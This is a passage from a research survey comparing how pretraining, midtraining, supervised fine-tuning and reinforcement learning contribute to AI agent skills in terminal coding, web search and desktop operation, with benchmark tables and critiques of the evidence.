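| SETA, Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | no SFT | 10.7 |
| TMAX, Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| TMAX, Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 | no SFT | 5.3 |
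| TMAX, Qwen3.5-4B | 15.5 | no SFT | 24.6 |
| TMAX, Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5 | no SFT | 29.6 |
| TMAX, Qwen3.6-27B | 43.6 | no SFT | 43.9 |

Shen and colleagues removed tasks too difficult for the starting model and trained on the remaining 560. In one example, the agent had to install a web server, customise its logs and limit the rate of requests. The starting model passed one of eight checks, whether or not it could reason at length before acting. The RL-trained model passed all eight after working around a missing command and a container that lacked the usual service manager. The trained model clearly made better use of the errors it encountered here, but one chosen example can't establish a general pattern.

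Imitation can do about as well as RL at this model size. Shen and colleagues compare their model with Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which learned from more than 254,000 trajectories by a teacher model and scores 13.0% ± 2.2 points. Their own model averages 10.7% ± 1.3 points, and the 12% they quote is its best evaluation run. The results are too close to say which method is better, but they show that RL can reach roughly the same level with far fewer tasks and no demonstrations of terminal work.

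The choice of starting model mattered more than RL. Shen and colleagues report that *Endless Terminals*, an earlier project, trained Qwen3-8B with SFT and RL and reached 6.7% on version 2.0. Ivison and colleagues reused its tasks to train Qwen3.5-9B and reached 28.4% on version 2.1. The two recipes differ, but Qwen3.5-9B already scored 20.5% before this training, so most of the gap comes from what its developers had done earlier, which may well have included RL on similar tasks.

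SFT does not always help either. Ivison and colleagues report that existing demonstration sets raised Qwen3-8B's scores by as much as 9 points but lowered those of Qwen3.5 models by as much as 10. The usual advice to start with SFT seems to hold only when the demonstrations are better than what the model already does.

Some of what the 9-billion-parameter TMAX model learned in RL carried over to other work. It solved more tasks in three harnesses it had not trained in, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. With a terminal available, its accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it had learned to use the terminal for geometry. A model that had only memorised the training harness would not improve like this. But the mathematics result fits the practical-skill reading of the ceiling quite well, since the model probably knew how to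 write geometry programs and had to learn when to do so.

### Why long RL runs collapse

RL for agents is also fragile. Ivison and colleagues often saw their runs collapse after about 300 steps. A collapse caused by a fault in the training system can look like evidence that the model has reached its limit.

One common fault comes from using separate programs to generate attempts and to update the model. Both calculate the probability of every token, but small numerical differences lead them to different results. The problem is worse in a mixture-of-experts model such as T1, in which a router sends each token through 8 of 256 small subnetworks in every layer. A tiny difference can change which subnetworks the router picks, and the update then adjusts weights that did not produce the action. Harnesses also cause errors when they convert the history to text and back on each turn, which sometimes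 splits the same words into different tokens.

These errors matter more for agents than for short answers because an agent generates so many tokens per attempt, around 10,000 in T1. Yang, Shi and colleagues recorded the exact tokens and subnetwork choices from each attempt and reused them during training. This cut the average disagreement in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013. Part of the remaining disagreement is the normal change from one update to the next. The paper does not report how much reusing these records improved the final score.

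Ivison and colleagues made their runs more stable by using higher numerical precision in the last layer and larger groups of attempts. More reliable sandboxes also helped, sometimes allowing a run that would have collapsed at step 300 to train smoothly to step 1,000. In one of T1's failed runs, a wrong setting in the agent's memory made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the history fail, so agents repeated work they had already done. None of these failures had much to do with what the model had learned in pretraining.

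### Midtraining followed by identical SFT

To measure what midtraining contributes, Singhal and colleagues trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model with and without it, then gave each copy the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. One midtrained copy was trained on the full mixture and another on a version without agent sessions, each for 100 billion tokens. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@3 (pass@8 for Terminal-Bench).

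| Benchmark | No midtraining | Midtraining without agent sessions | Full midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.7 / 69.8 | 60.5 / 72.6 | 63.5 / 73.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9 / 72.7 | 57.1 / 72.7 | 59.6 / 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.9 / 44.9 | 18.5 / 34.8 | 25.1 / 43.8 |

Agent sessions made up about a tenth of the full mixture but supplied most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Repositories and code changes raised pass@3 on SWE-bench Verified by 2.8 points, and adding the sessions raised it by another 0.6. The other benchmarks do not show this pattern, in which natural code widens what the model can solve and agent sessions make it reliable. Singhal and colleagues also warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

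In a longer experiment with 500 billion midtraining tokens, pass@1 rose by 1.0 to 7.0 points on four benchmarks, and pass@k rose by 2.3 to 4.7. Singhal and colleagues conclude that midtraining expands the set of tasks the model can solve and makes it more reliable. But with k at 3 or 8, greater reliability alone could explain both gains. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, and raising the rate to 30% increases that chance to 66%.

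The results across harnesses suggest that much of the benefit came from learning to operate unfamiliar software. Without midtraining, the model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness but only 42.1% in Codex. After full midtraining, the scores were 63.5% and 61.1%. The average gain over six harnesses was 11.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for midtraining without agent sessions. Before midtraining, the model could already fix some bugs in OpenHands that it failed to fix in Codex, so its gain in Codex was evidently not all new programming skill.

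Midtraining helped a larger Nemotron model, with 120 billion parameters, less consistently. It raised the model's DeepSWE score from 11.7% to 15.7% but lowered its SWE-bench Pro score from 53.9% to 51.8%. Singhal and colleagues also did not test using the same tokens for longer SFT, so the sessions may help because they add practice at agent work, regardless of the training stage.

### Four checkpoints given the same agent lessons

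Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, followed one model through more training stages, starting from a base model in the strict sense, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. They first trained it to fix bugs in a simpler workflow without an agent loop, where it chooses which files to change in one response and writes the edit in another.

They kept four checkpoints:

- the base model;
- the model after about 150 billion tokens of midtraining on code changes and synthetic data;
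- the model after SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1;
- the model after RL on writing edits and tests, with a reward only if running the tests confirmed the result.

They then trained every checkpoint on the same agent sessions and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The RL checkpoint needed only 100 sessions to match the best single-attempt score the base model reached with all 5,016. But the midtrained checkpoint was about level with the later two once it had trained on 200 sessions. So the workflow training let the model learn to work as an agent from far fewer sessions, and most of that gain seems to have come from midtraining.

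RL helped the agent benefit from longer attempts. After all 5,016 sessions, the agent built on the base model levelled off at around 50 turns, the one built on the midtrained model at around 60, and the one built on the model with reasoning SFT at around 70. The agent built on the RL model was still improving beyond 70 turns.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also checked whether each agent's first fix was correct, before it reran any tests. Across three runs of the 500 tasks, the first fix worked in 484 attempts by the agent built on the base model and 605 by the one built on the RL checkpoint. Further testing and revision raised the totals to 578 and 718, which widened the gap only from 121 to 140. Another language model decided where each agent's first fix ended, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the earlier stages mainly made the model better at writing repairs, and all four agents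 learned the multi-turn loop largely by imitation.

This RL was not agentic, so the experiment can't show what learning from whole trajectories would have added. The experiment also began by dropping problems the model had failed 16 times in a row. Some of these became solvable during training, and Yang, Wang and colleagues put them back. This is a small sign that RL expanded what the model could solve, but 16 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%.

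### Where the demonstrations come from

Even if a model learns a skill by imitation during SFT or midtraining rather than through RL, this doesn't show that the pretraining ceiling survives, because the behaviour it imitates must first be produced. In these studies, another model usually produced it.

| Study | Source of demonstrations | Source of RL tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Not described beyond the type of SFT | Automated synthesis, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as auditor |
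| SETA | None | Claude Opus 4.6, working from online questions and notebooks |
| TMAX, Qwen3.5 models | None | Gemini-3-Pro, with repairs by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Singhal and colleagues | SFT mostly from GLM-5.2; midtraining sessions partly from earlier teacher models | A short check with 14 mixed environments |
| Kimi-Dev | DeepSeek R1 for reasoning; Claude 3.7 Sonnet for agent sessions | Existing sets of software issues |

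DeepSeek trained R1 with RL, and the developers of the other teachers very probably used RL too. When a student copies such a teacher, the gain is counted as the student's SFT gain, although RL may have produced the behaviour. Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can take a student past its own limits therefore doesn't settle which stage supplied the skill. If RL gave the teacher a new skill, the student has a skill that no model's pretraining supplied. If RL only made the teacher more reliable, the skill came from the teacher's pretraining, which may have been much larger than the student's.

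Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the teacher could do before its own RL and whether an earlier model had taught it. Comparing the student's checkpoints can't show this, and the teacher's history is not public for most commercial models.

Stronger models can also influence RL by writing the tasks. A task reveals less than a demonstration, because the agent still has to find the solution. To test how much this matters, Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write, check and repair about 3,100 tasks for its own training. The model reached 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 29.6% when it trained on the full set made by stronger models. Most of the gain from RL in this case therefore came without a stronger teacher, although Qwen3.5-9B may have learned from one before the experiment.

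Even a strict base model may get some of its agentic skill from other models' RL. More than half of the tokens in Kimi-Dev's midtraining were synthetic reasoning and agent interactions, and the agentic pretraining data in *No Second Run* came mostly from other models too. A base model trained on such data could show agentic skill before any RL of its own, but that skill would come from pretraining only in the sense that the model learned it then.

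## Sustained web research

Commit histories, bug reports and code reviews record how people built software, and some of these records end up in pretraining data. Research leaves much less of a record, because people publish the answer and perhaps their sources, but rarely the searches that found nothing.

A sample question from the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by a team at Alibaba, gives an idea of the work involved. An army officer governed a territory in western North America, and his report on a mineral discovery there led to a commemorative coin. His mounted regiment fought a neighbouring country in the year of the coin, took a new name just over a decade later, joined a new division in the early 1920s, and swapped places with another regiment in the 1930s. Which one? (The 12th Cavalry.)

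Hardly anything in the question is a good search term. The agent has to guess that the discovery was gold in California, search for the coin to test the guess, identify the officer and his regiment, and then trace the regiment's history over almost a century. If it guesses silver in Nevada, the dates won't fit and it has to drop the guess. It also has to keep track of which clues it has confirmed, judge which pages to trust, and decide when it has checked enough.

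Pretraining text shows some of this. Encyclopaedias connect facts, and historians argue in print about which sources are reliable. But records of a query followed by its results, or of a lead abandoned after ten searches, are much rarer. The Tongyi team likewise thinks that web text and ordinary instruction data lack both research-level questions and agentic behaviour. Pretraining therefore plausibly teaches a model more about reading and combining sources than about searching.

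The harness can make up for some of what is missing. *Harness-1* (2026) instructs its agent to split the question into constraints, search again from a different angle, verify uncertain claims, and stop when the documents it has collected are sufficient, all within 40 turns.

### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the simplest version of RL for search. The prompt tells the model to reason first and allows it to search any number of times before answering. When the model writes a query between two markers, a program pauses generation, fetches three passages from Wikipedia, inserts them into the response and lets the model continue. The model gets no separate reward for a good query. Its reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

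The response now contains text that the model did not write. Without a correction, a successful attempt would make the retrieved passages more probable too, as if reciting Wikipedia had been part of the solution. Jin and colleagues therefore mask those passages. If L_t is the usual RL objective for token t, and I_t is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones, the objective for the whole response is

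Σ_t I_t · L_t / Σ_t I_t

Masking raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. The table compares the masked version with other ways of using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search, no RL | 18.1% |
| Prompted to search while reasoning, no RL | 20.6% |
| One automatic search on the question, no RL | 30.4% |
| RL without search | 27.6% |
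| RL with search | 43.1% |

RL with search did far better than RL or search alone. The comparison is imperfect because the models tested without RL were instruction-tuned, while the models trained with RL started from the base version. With a 3-billion-parameter model, RL with search beat a single automatic search by only 3 to 6 points.

The base model had no demonstrations of searching. Its responses became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler, and then the number of searches and the reward rose together. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains models to search without examples of reasoning to imitate. RL can evidently make repeated searching common in a base model guided only by a prompt. But the prompt explained the format and invited the model to search, and the model must have written some valid searches for the reward to reinforce. Jin and colleagues did not sample the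 base model repeatedly, so their result does not show that the new successes lay outside its effective support.

Starting from a base model did not seem to be a lasting disadvantage. The instruction-tuned model learned faster, but both reached a similar training reward. On the test questions, the base model scored 4.6 points higher than the instruction-tuned model with PPO and 4.6 points lower with GRPO, so differences of this size between single runs probably mean little.

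### What each stage adds on BrowseComp

Most of Jin and colleagues' questions require only one or a few searches. BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and the Tongyi team allows its agent up to 128 tool calls on each.

Three projects with overlapping teams trained Qwen3 models of the same size, about 30 billion parameters, for this kind of work. *WebSailor-V2* (2025) reports scores after SFT and after RL. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a midtraining stage of about 300 billion tokens, followed by SFT but no RL, and named the resulting agent AgentFounder. Tongyi DeepResearch combines midtraining, SFT and RL, then averages the weights of several variants.

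| Model and training | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| Post-trained Qwen3 with tools, no research training | 0.5% |
| WebSailor-V2 after SFT | 24.4% |
| WebSailor-V2 after RL | 35.3% |
| AgentFounder recipe without midtraining, three SFT datasets | 24.5% to 28.6% |
| AgentFounder with midtraining, same SFT datasets | 31.4% to 39.9% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, all stages | 43.4% |

SFT produced the largest gain, from almost none of the questions answered correctly to about a quarter. RL then added 11 points in WebSailor-V2, and midtraining added 4 to 14 points in AgentFounder, depending on the SFT data. The 3.5-point difference between AgentFounder and Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the two also differ in other ways and the Tongyi report gives no BrowseComp score from before RL.

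The score of 0.5% understates the untrained model's ability. Su and colleagues report that it answered 46.9% of the questions in WebWalkerQA, another test of finding information on websites, so it could already use the tools. As with coding agents, some of the gain from SFT may come from the RL used to train the teacher models, since the Tongyi team took its demonstrations from strong open models.

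Much of AgentFounder's midtraining data contains no live searches. In one kind, a model analyses a question, then either writes a first tool call that is never run or reasons to an answer without tools. The other kind starts from recorded sessions, lists alternative actions at each step, and shows which one the agent took and whether the session succeeded. In a smaller experiment, 50 billion tokens of the first kind raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.9% to 31.4%, and pass@3 from 38.0% to 49.9%. A mixture of both kinds did no better on BrowseComp. Apparently, practice at planning and reasoning was enough for this gain, even without practice at reacting to search results.

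Repeated sampling provides a good argument for the ceiling. One version of AgentFounder, without any RL training, solved 31.5% of BrowseComp questions in a single attempt and 75.8% within 16. An 11-point gain in single attempts, like WebSailor-V2's, could come entirely from questions that the starting model already solved occasionally. However, this applies AgentFounder's results to a different model. *WebSailor* (2025), an earlier project, compares the same model before and after RL, but with at most three attempts. If there is a ceiling at 75.8% or somewhat higher, midtraining and SFT helped to set it.

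As in some of the coding projects, the Tongyi team starts RL without the questions that its SFT model always fails or always solves. During RL, it tests later checkpoints on the full collection and adds questions that have become moderately difficult. Some of these may be questions that the SFT model never solved, but the report does not give the number of times that model attempted each question.

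Imitation can reproduce the results of RL on familiar tasks, though perhaps less well on others. *KARL* compared two ways of training a model on two search tasks. It trained one model with RL on both tasks together. It also trained a separate expert on each task with RL, then trained a single model to imitate both. The two models did about equally well on the training tasks, but the one trained directly with RL generalised better to other tasks.

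### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the Tongyi team's comparison, which mostly dates from September 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research had the best BrowseComp score, 51.5%. By July 2026, *SearchArt* (2026) listed GPT-5.3 at 77.3%, GPT-5.4 at 82.7% and GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. These scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from RL, better pretraining or a better harness.

BrowseComp has several successors. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 questions in Chinese, GPT-5.4 scores 75.3% and Tongyi DeepResearch 46.7%. Post-training raised the score of SearchArt's 27-billion-parameter model on the same set by 12.3 points, from about 62% to about 74%. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can check whether an agent found the right evidence as well as whether it answered correctly.

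All these figures compare systems with one another. The Tongyi report calls its synthetic training questions "super-human level" but gives no human score on them or on BrowseComp, so its results don't show how the agent compares with a person given the same time and tools.

### How searching changes during RL

In the Tongyi team's experiments, RL seems to have fitted the agent's effort to the context available rather than always increasing it. The team trained with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the reward rose in all three runs. Responses grew longer under the largest limit, stayed about the same under the middle one and became shorter under the smallest. The agent also learned some of its persistence from SFT, where more than a fifth of the demonstrations exceeded 32,000 tokens and ten tool calls.

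An agent that searches more may also be repeating itself. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts distinct queries. Under two earlier RL methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, the number of distinct queries fell during training, and the share of relevant documents that the agents found hardly changed. Both measures rose under the paper's own method, SARL, which trains the agent to recognise when its evidence is insufficient. RL can thus teach agents to revise their queries, but training on search tasks does not reliably do so.

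The usual reward is even less effective for teaching an agent when to stop. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers train leading search agents mostly on whether the final answer is correct. An agent that admits it has not found enough evidence therefore gets the same zero as one that answers wrongly, so guessing cannot lower its score. The paper adds abstention as a possible final action and trains the agent to use it.

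There is less evidence about verification. Search counts and response lengths don't show whether an agent is checking a promising answer or still looking for its first lead.

### Better searching or better reading

The trained agent may search much as it did before but make better use of what it finds, which is how Zhai and colleagues explain their results on HotPotQA. This matters for the pretraining ceiling because pretraining covers reading and combining texts better than it covers the other parts of research. If most of the gain comes from better reading and combining, RL has mainly made an existing skill more reliable.

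Experiments that remove one component show that reading matters. *R-Search* (2025) uses a reward to train a model to extract the relevant evidence before it answers. Removing that step and its reward lowered average scores on seven question sets by about 3 points for one model and 1.4 for another. The flat retrieval curves for AutoRefine and ReSeek also suggest that reading matters, since any improvement in their answers would have to come mostly from how they used the documents.

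But better searching helps too. *SmartSearch* (2026) scores the quality of each query, and adding that score to the RL reward produced significant gains over training on the final answer alone. In its SFT stage, keeping only the sessions with good queries gave better results than using all of them, with 60% of the data. These experiments show that models can be trained to search better and that this improves results, but not that a reward for the final answer, which most of the systems above rely on, improves searching.

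Jin and colleagues' experiment lacks a control in which RL trains the model to answer from the passages returned by one automatic search, with a query the model doesn't choose. The model scored 30.4% without RL and 43.1% after RL that let it search freely. If the control had scored 40%, most of that gain would have come from better reading.

The two skills are harder to separate on longer tasks, because what the agent reads determines what it searches for next. The starting model's poor second queries on HotPotQA, for example, could count as a failure of reading or of searching. BrowseComp-Plus would allow a more direct test, in which the starting model and the trained agent swap the documents they found. If the trained agent's documents proved more useful, that could still be because it had read earlier ones more carefully, so researchers would need to swap documents after individual searches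 as well as at the end.

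## Operating a desktop: locating elements and completing tasks

Pretraining text contains even less of what an agent needs to operate a desktop. A manual may tell the reader to open the Format menu, but it won't give the menu's position in pixels. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) notes that much of the available data on using such interfaces lists actions without the reasoning behind them.

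A computer-use agent usually works from screenshots. The harness sends the model the task and a screenshot, and the model replies with a command such as click(300, 540), which means to click the point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The harness carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot. Other commands type text, press key combinations, scroll or drag, and the agent can also declare the task finished or impossible.

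Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the OSWorld benchmark, gives the example of a task in GIMP, a photo editor. The agent has to fill an image's background layer with green and leave the other layer alone, which takes about six actions. To do this, the agent needs some knowledge of the application, such as that a fill affects only the selected layer. It must also find the background layer's row on a crowded screen, a skill called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. And it has to plan the steps in order, notice if the wrong layer turns green, and undo the mistake. Of these skills, pretraining probably covers knowledge of the application best, because people write a lot about how software works.

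### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. A script inspects the machine after each task, for instance by opening the saved spreadsheet, so any method that produces the right result counts. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes each.

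GPT-4 did best, completing 12.24% of the tasks. Instead of screenshots, it read the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen with their coordinates. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%. Showing a model worked examples in the prompt did not reveal a hidden skill. It scored 2.79% from screenshots, although Xie and colleagues partly blame that prompt's lack of history for the low score.

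Anthropic released the first version of Claude that could operate a desktop in October 2024, and OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired version of OSWorld. The later figures below all use that version and come from XLANG Lab's *OpenCUA* (2025), Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

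| Date | System | Version | Harness | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Original | One model, accessibility tree | 15 | 12.24% |
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | Original | One model, screenshots | 15 | 5.80% |
| 2025 rerun | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Verified | One model | 100 | 31.4% |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Verified | One model | 50 | 43.9% |
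| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | Verified | Agentic framework | Not stated | 60.76% |
| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | Verified | One model, screenshots | 50 | 44.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | One model | 15 | 42.9% |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | One model | 100 | 61.4% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | Not stated | Not stated | 83.5% |

A higher step limit can raise a score without any change in the model. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, completed 31.2% of tasks with 15 steps and 43.9% with 50. But step limits don't explain all of the rise since 2024, because scores also rose with the limit fixed at 15 steps, from a best of 12.24% in 2024 to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

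The tasks changed as well. XLANG Lab dealt with about 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed their layout and scripts that rejected correct solutions. The lab says it mainly changed the scoring and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that most of the instructions had been updated and that about another 10% have changed since then. Some of the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 rows may therefore come from the repairs. Opus 4.8's score also can't be fairly compared with the students' lower score, because the students worked on the original tasks.

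Agents can also complete OSWorld tasks by using code in place of the mouse. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and that in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. In *ComputerRL* (2025), GPT-4o's score rose without further training from 11.2% with the GUI alone to 26.2% when it could also call programming interfaces. According to *OpenGCUA* (2026), newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra's choose how to use the computer. Part of the progress on OSWorld is therefore progress in coding, for which pretraining data is plentiful.

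### Finishing a task and getting partway

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the company's guidelines, match receipts to bank records, find an employee number in an old report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through.

The benchmark reports two scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks the agent finished entirely, while partial credit averages the points earned at about 27 checkpoints per task. With a limit of 500 steps, Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 20.6% on binary completion and 54.8% on partial credit. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% and 53.3% for its largest model. On 108 tasks, the 0.6-point lead in binary completion is less than one task.

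OpenAI's later figure of 72.6% includes partial credit, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not with 20.6%. Readers can't tell from it how many tasks the agent finished. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 74% with partial credit and 0% on binary completion. The harness also affects the comparison. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, lets an agent run shell commands directly, while the official baselines mostly rely on GUI actions.

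*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents on these tasks forgot constraints, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their results. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair combined. Difficulty with clicking does not explain most of the failures. So planning and recovery is now the weakest of the three skills, at least for frontier models on long tasks.

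### Training a model to click in the right place

Grounding is easy to test separately. *SeeClick* (2024) introduced ScreenSpot, which has more than 1,200 instructions for screenshots of phones, desktops and websites. Each instruction refers to one element, and the model succeeds if it clicks inside the box around that element. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) does the same for professional software, such as engineering design and video editing programs. *GUI-Actor* (2025) reports that it has 1,581 tasks from 23 applications, and *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives its maximum resolution as 5120 × 2880 pixels. On a screen that size, a random click would hit a 20 × 20 pixel icon about once in 37,000 tries.

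Training data for grounding is easy to collect, because software already records where it draws each element. *OpenCUA* took 189,000 labelled boxes from accessibility trees and added existing collections of labelled screenshots. For RL, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) built artificial desktops by stacking application windows over a background image. It ran the starting model on each task eight times and dropped tasks that the model got right more than three quarters of the time.

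The RL reward can use the same rule as the benchmark. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) writes it as

R = 1 if x₁ ≤ x̂ ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ ŷ ≤ y₂, and R = 0 otherwise

where (x̂, ŷ) is the predicted click and the other coordinates are the edges of the box. With this reward, a click one pixel outside the box earns the same zero as a click on the opposite side of the screen. If a whole group of clicks misses, GRPO learns nothing from it. *GUI-G²* (2025) therefore uses a reward that falls off smoothly with distance from the centre of the element, which gives the model some credit for a near miss.

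RL can improve grounding with fairly little data. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) used 18,500 examples and reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, starting from a model already trained for GUI work. The same method raised the score of a general vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) from 26.8% to 38.7%. Rival methods used up to about ten million examples. This efficiency suggests that the starting models already had much of the skill. *GUI-Spotlight* also gives the model tools for narrowing its search to part of the screen, so RL on click positions may not account for the entire gain.

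A model can be good at grounding and still fail at most tasks. *OpenCUA* compares its own smaller model, trained on demonstrations of computer use, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The two ground elements about equally well. Qwen2.5-VL scores 87.0% and the smaller model 88.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot. On OSWorld-G, which tests grounding on screens from OSWorld, they score 46.5% and 45.7%. Yet Qwen2.5-VL completes only 3.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while the smaller model completes 23.0%. The smaller model's advantage must come mostly from something other than grounding, such as knowing the applications, planning, or simply using the harness correctly.

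### What demonstrations and RL add to whole tasks

*OpenCUA* improved a model's desktop use through SFT, without adding any RL. Its developers recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, then trained on these and other trajectories. Before this SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had already been post-trained, completed 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. The resulting model, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% with the same limit of 100 steps. XLANG Lab credits the success of OpenCUA and the earlier UI-TARS models primarily to large amounts of human trajectory data.

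This makes desktop work different from coding, because people supplied most of the mouse and keyboard actions, while the coding demonstrations mostly came from models that had probably been through RL. Training on the actions alone, from about 27,000 trajectories, gave a success rate of only 4.4%. The developers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning behind each step, including comments on earlier mistakes. In a smaller experiment, adding this kind of reflection raised success from 11.5% to 15.3%. OpenCUA-72B also learned from 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced with the help of a grounding model, so some of what it learned may still trace back to RL in other models.

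RL adds less than this in the published comparisons. UI-TARS-2 went from 43.0% on OSWorld after SFT to 47.5% after RL, a gain of about 17 tasks. Most of its RL tasks took place in a browser, so the improvement is a sign that the training carried over to other applications. On AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, the score rose from 64.6% to 73.3%. However, these figures don't cleanly separate SFT from RL, because ByteDance trained the model in cycles and added each RL model's successful attempts to the next round's SFT data. The 43.0% therefore already reflects some earlier RL.

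*ComputerRL* alternates RL with SFT to prevent the model from settling too early on a narrow range of actions. Its agent reached 42.0% after one phase of RL and 45.8% after SFT and a second phase of RL, so the 3.8-point gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

*OS-Helix* (2026) separates the training stages better. It uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that can both click and run code. RL without SFT raised the model's OSWorld score by only 1.70 points. SFT provided most of the improvement, and RL after SFT gave the best result, 66.44%. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) also found that removing the preparatory training hurt its RL most. These results fit the effective-support reading of the ceiling, though demonstrations can evidently move that ceiling.

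The benefits of RL don't always extend to other applications. *ComputerSD* (2026) used ordinary GRPO as a baseline for its own method, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. GRPO raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.2% on the kinds of OSWorld task used in training, but lowered it from 23.0% to 21.6% on held-out kinds. On a separate set of Windows tasks, the success rate rose from 19.2% to 23.3%. The model may have learned both habits that work on many desktops and knowledge that applies only to the programs it practised on.

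### Browser games learned from near zero

ByteDance also trained UI-TARS-2 to play browser games using the same clicks and key presses. The game results are better evidence that RL can teach something new. In Infinity-Loop, a puzzle game, the model's average score rose from 1.6 after SFT to 6.1 after RL, close to the human score of 6.58. In Free-the-key, it rose from 0.00 to 0.70, compared with a human score of 5.54. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* interprets learning from near zero as a real increase in the model's ability to reason about games.

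That may be right, but the report doesn't test how often the SFT model would have reached such scores over thousands of games. The model had also trained on the games it was playing. It did less well in other games, and its score in Gem-11 fell from 84.9 to 63.9. The report suggests that some of the plateaus reflect a limit on reasoning set by the starting model.

The report also found that the model's choices often became more varied during RL, in both games and GUI work, whereas RL on text reasoning usually makes them more predictable. More varied attempts could help an agent find new solutions, but, as with the search agents, variety alone doesn't show that it has learned a new skill.

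### What repeated attempts can show so far

A gain of 4 or 5 points after RL is small compared with what SFT models can gain from more attempts. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in one attempt and 39.2% within 16, with up to 50 steps per attempt. As with the search agents, a gain the size of UI-TARS-2's could come from tasks the model already completed occasionally before RL.

Repeated attempts on a desktop also measure more than the model's range of ideas. *OpenCUA* repeated the test at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable token, and the score still rose from 20.1% with one attempt to 38.6% with 16. Small differences between runs, such as the system date, changed what the agent did. Some failures were also due to minor mistakes, such as not clicking Save. If RL trains an agent to click Save consistently, it improves reliability without adding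 much skill.

*CaptchaArena* (2026) compares SFT and RL over several attempts, using agents trained on the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 11.4% to 70.5%, but RL contributed only 1.2 points of that gain on single attempts. Within five attempts, RL's advantage over the SFT model was 0.8 points. The narrower gap fits a gain in reliability, but both differences are small and five attempts are very few. A test like the one Zhai and colleagues ran on search is needed for OSWorld.

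In desktop work, models learned a skill that pretraining text hardly contains, and in the open projects they learned most of it by imitation. This evidence is therefore much stronger against the idea that pretraining must supply every skill than against the claim that RL only amplifies existing ones. For Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading commercial systems, we can't tell from a final score how much each training stage contributed.

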